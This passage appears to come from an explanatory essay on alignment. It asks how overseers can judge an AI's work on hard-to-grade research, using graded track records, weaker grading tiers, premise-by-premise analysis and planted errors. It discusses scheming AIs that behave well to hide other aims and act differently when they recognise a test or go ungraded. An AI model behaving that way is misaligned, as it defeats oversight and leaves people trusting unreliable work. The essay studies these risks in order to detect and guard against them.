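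Greenblatt mostly assumes that other methods have already ruled out scheming, in which an AI deliberately behaves well to hide other aims. He also assumes that the AI doesn't act differently because it recognises a test. Even then, he expects it will be hard to tell whether an AI does good work on confusing, open-ended problems, and he proposes several kinds of evidence.

Developers could test the AI in a field that people understand better, such as string theory, after removing the relevant results from its training data. They could also test whether it reproduces or improves on unpublished research. MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk both have unpublished work that may resemble the research that is hardest to check. A third option is to give forecasting questions to an AI that has never trained on forecasting. The results are easy to grade, and good forecasts may need the same judgement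 as good strategy.

Greenblatt's most direct answer to the critics is to weaken the grading deliberately and measure how much worse the model's work gets. Developers would train four copies of a model, with graders spending 15 minutes per answer for the first copy, 1 hour for the second, 4 hours for the third and 16 hours for the fourth. Experts would then spend a week checking each piece of work the trained copies produce. If the share of sound work rises with grading time from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, quality depends heavily on how carefully people graded the training answers, which is a bad sign for tasks that people can't grade reliably even in 16 hours. If the shares are 88%, 89%, 90% and 90%, better grading hardly matters, and there is more reason to expect good work on tasks that people can't grade reliably.

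This would make Yudkowsky's question about the essay judges measurable. If worse judges produced an AI with correspondingly worse views, developers would see it in the results. But the experts who take a week also have limits, and the results wouldn't show any error they share with the 15-minute graders. Greenblatt doesn't expect such clean measurements in practice, and he doesn't think behavioural tests can give a high level of assurance.

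For long projects, developers could run a trial a fifth as long as the real work, so that they would only have to extrapolate by a factor of five. The main obstacle is grading, because people may need years to judge the results of a project that would have taken them years to do. Some of the work, such as building a more capable AI, is also too dangerous to try out.

Greenblatt thinks the first AI only needs to be about as capable and well-intentioned as a group of good human safety researchers, because it would then improve its successors faster than they go wrong. He acknowledges that such researchers disagree strongly with one another, but thinks many of them would do well enough. One critic who replied to Clymer's post was less reassured by the comparison with people, and argued that most groups given the job of solving alignment would eventually drift into doing something else.

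### The inference, premise by premise

The overseer with 1,000 graded answers, 98% of them right, wants to conclude that about 98% of her 200 ungraded answers are right too. Written out, her argument is:

1. The ungraded questions are of the same kind as the graded ones.
2. The model behaves the same way when nobody can grade its answer.
3. The grades in the track record are right.
4. Therefore, the model is about as accurate on the ungraded questions as on the graded ones.

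If the premises hold, only ordinary sampling error remains. But the 98% doesn't support any of the premises, so she needs separate evidence for each. If she is 90% confident in each one and they are independent, she should be only about 73% confident that all three hold.

Graded and ungraded questions are of the same kind if they are alike in whatever affects the model's accuracy. The best evidence of this would be that the graded questions were chosen at random, which is possible when any question could be graded but grading them all would be too expensive. Otherwise, an overseer can look for a reason why the same skill should answer both sets. Astronomers, for example, use the same methods to calculate past and future eclipses. Tests on finished research, and experiments that vary how hard the work is to check, would also help if accuracy stayed level as the questions became more like the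 overseer's.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt this premise for alignment research, because nobody can confirm that a proxy and the true task need the same skill. The critic who used the musician example doubts it for any new kind of responsibility. Carlsmith accepts something like it for research that experiments can test, but is much less confident about more philosophical research. The participants' results in the study by Vafa and colleagues are a reason not to settle the question by informal judgment.

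Randomly grading ordinary work helps show whether an AI behaves the same way when ungraded, but only on questions that someone can grade. A probe of the model's internals would also help if it follows the truth on graded questions and has also worked on other questions where the model's answers were false. Greenblatt suggests misleading an AI about how people will test it and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

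Yudkowsky and Habryka doubt that anyone can establish this premise for very capable systems, since a model that hides its aims would pass the same tests as one that has nothing to hide. A practical objection in the replies to Clymer's post is that an AI that knows a field can tell original research from a problem people already know how to grade. Developers could hide the difference by withholding knowledge from the AI, but that might leave it unable to do the research. Clymer is more hopeful that researchers can learn to detect faking.

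The premise that the grades are correct has the strongest support when something other than opinion settles the answer, such as a computer-checked proof or an event that has since happened. When people do the grading, a more expert group can regrade a random sample of the answers, including those the first group approved. Recchia and colleagues give a reason to doubt grades from people who don't know the subject, however long they spend on research. Yudkowsky doubts that even experts grade correctly when the subject is AI safety.

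The overseer can also estimate what share of errors her graders catch by planting some herself, much as Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team hide mistakes in a set of research papers for another team to find. Suppose she plants 50 errors and her graders catch 40, or 80%. They also mark 20 of the model's own 1,000 answers wrong, which would put its accuracy at 98% if they had caught every error. If they catch the model's errors at the same rate as the planted ones, it made about 25, and its accuracy is 97.5%. But training may have removed the errors that graders notice and left the ones they miss. If her graders catch only 20% of the remaining errors, the model made about 100, and its accuracy on the questions she thought she had checked is 90%.
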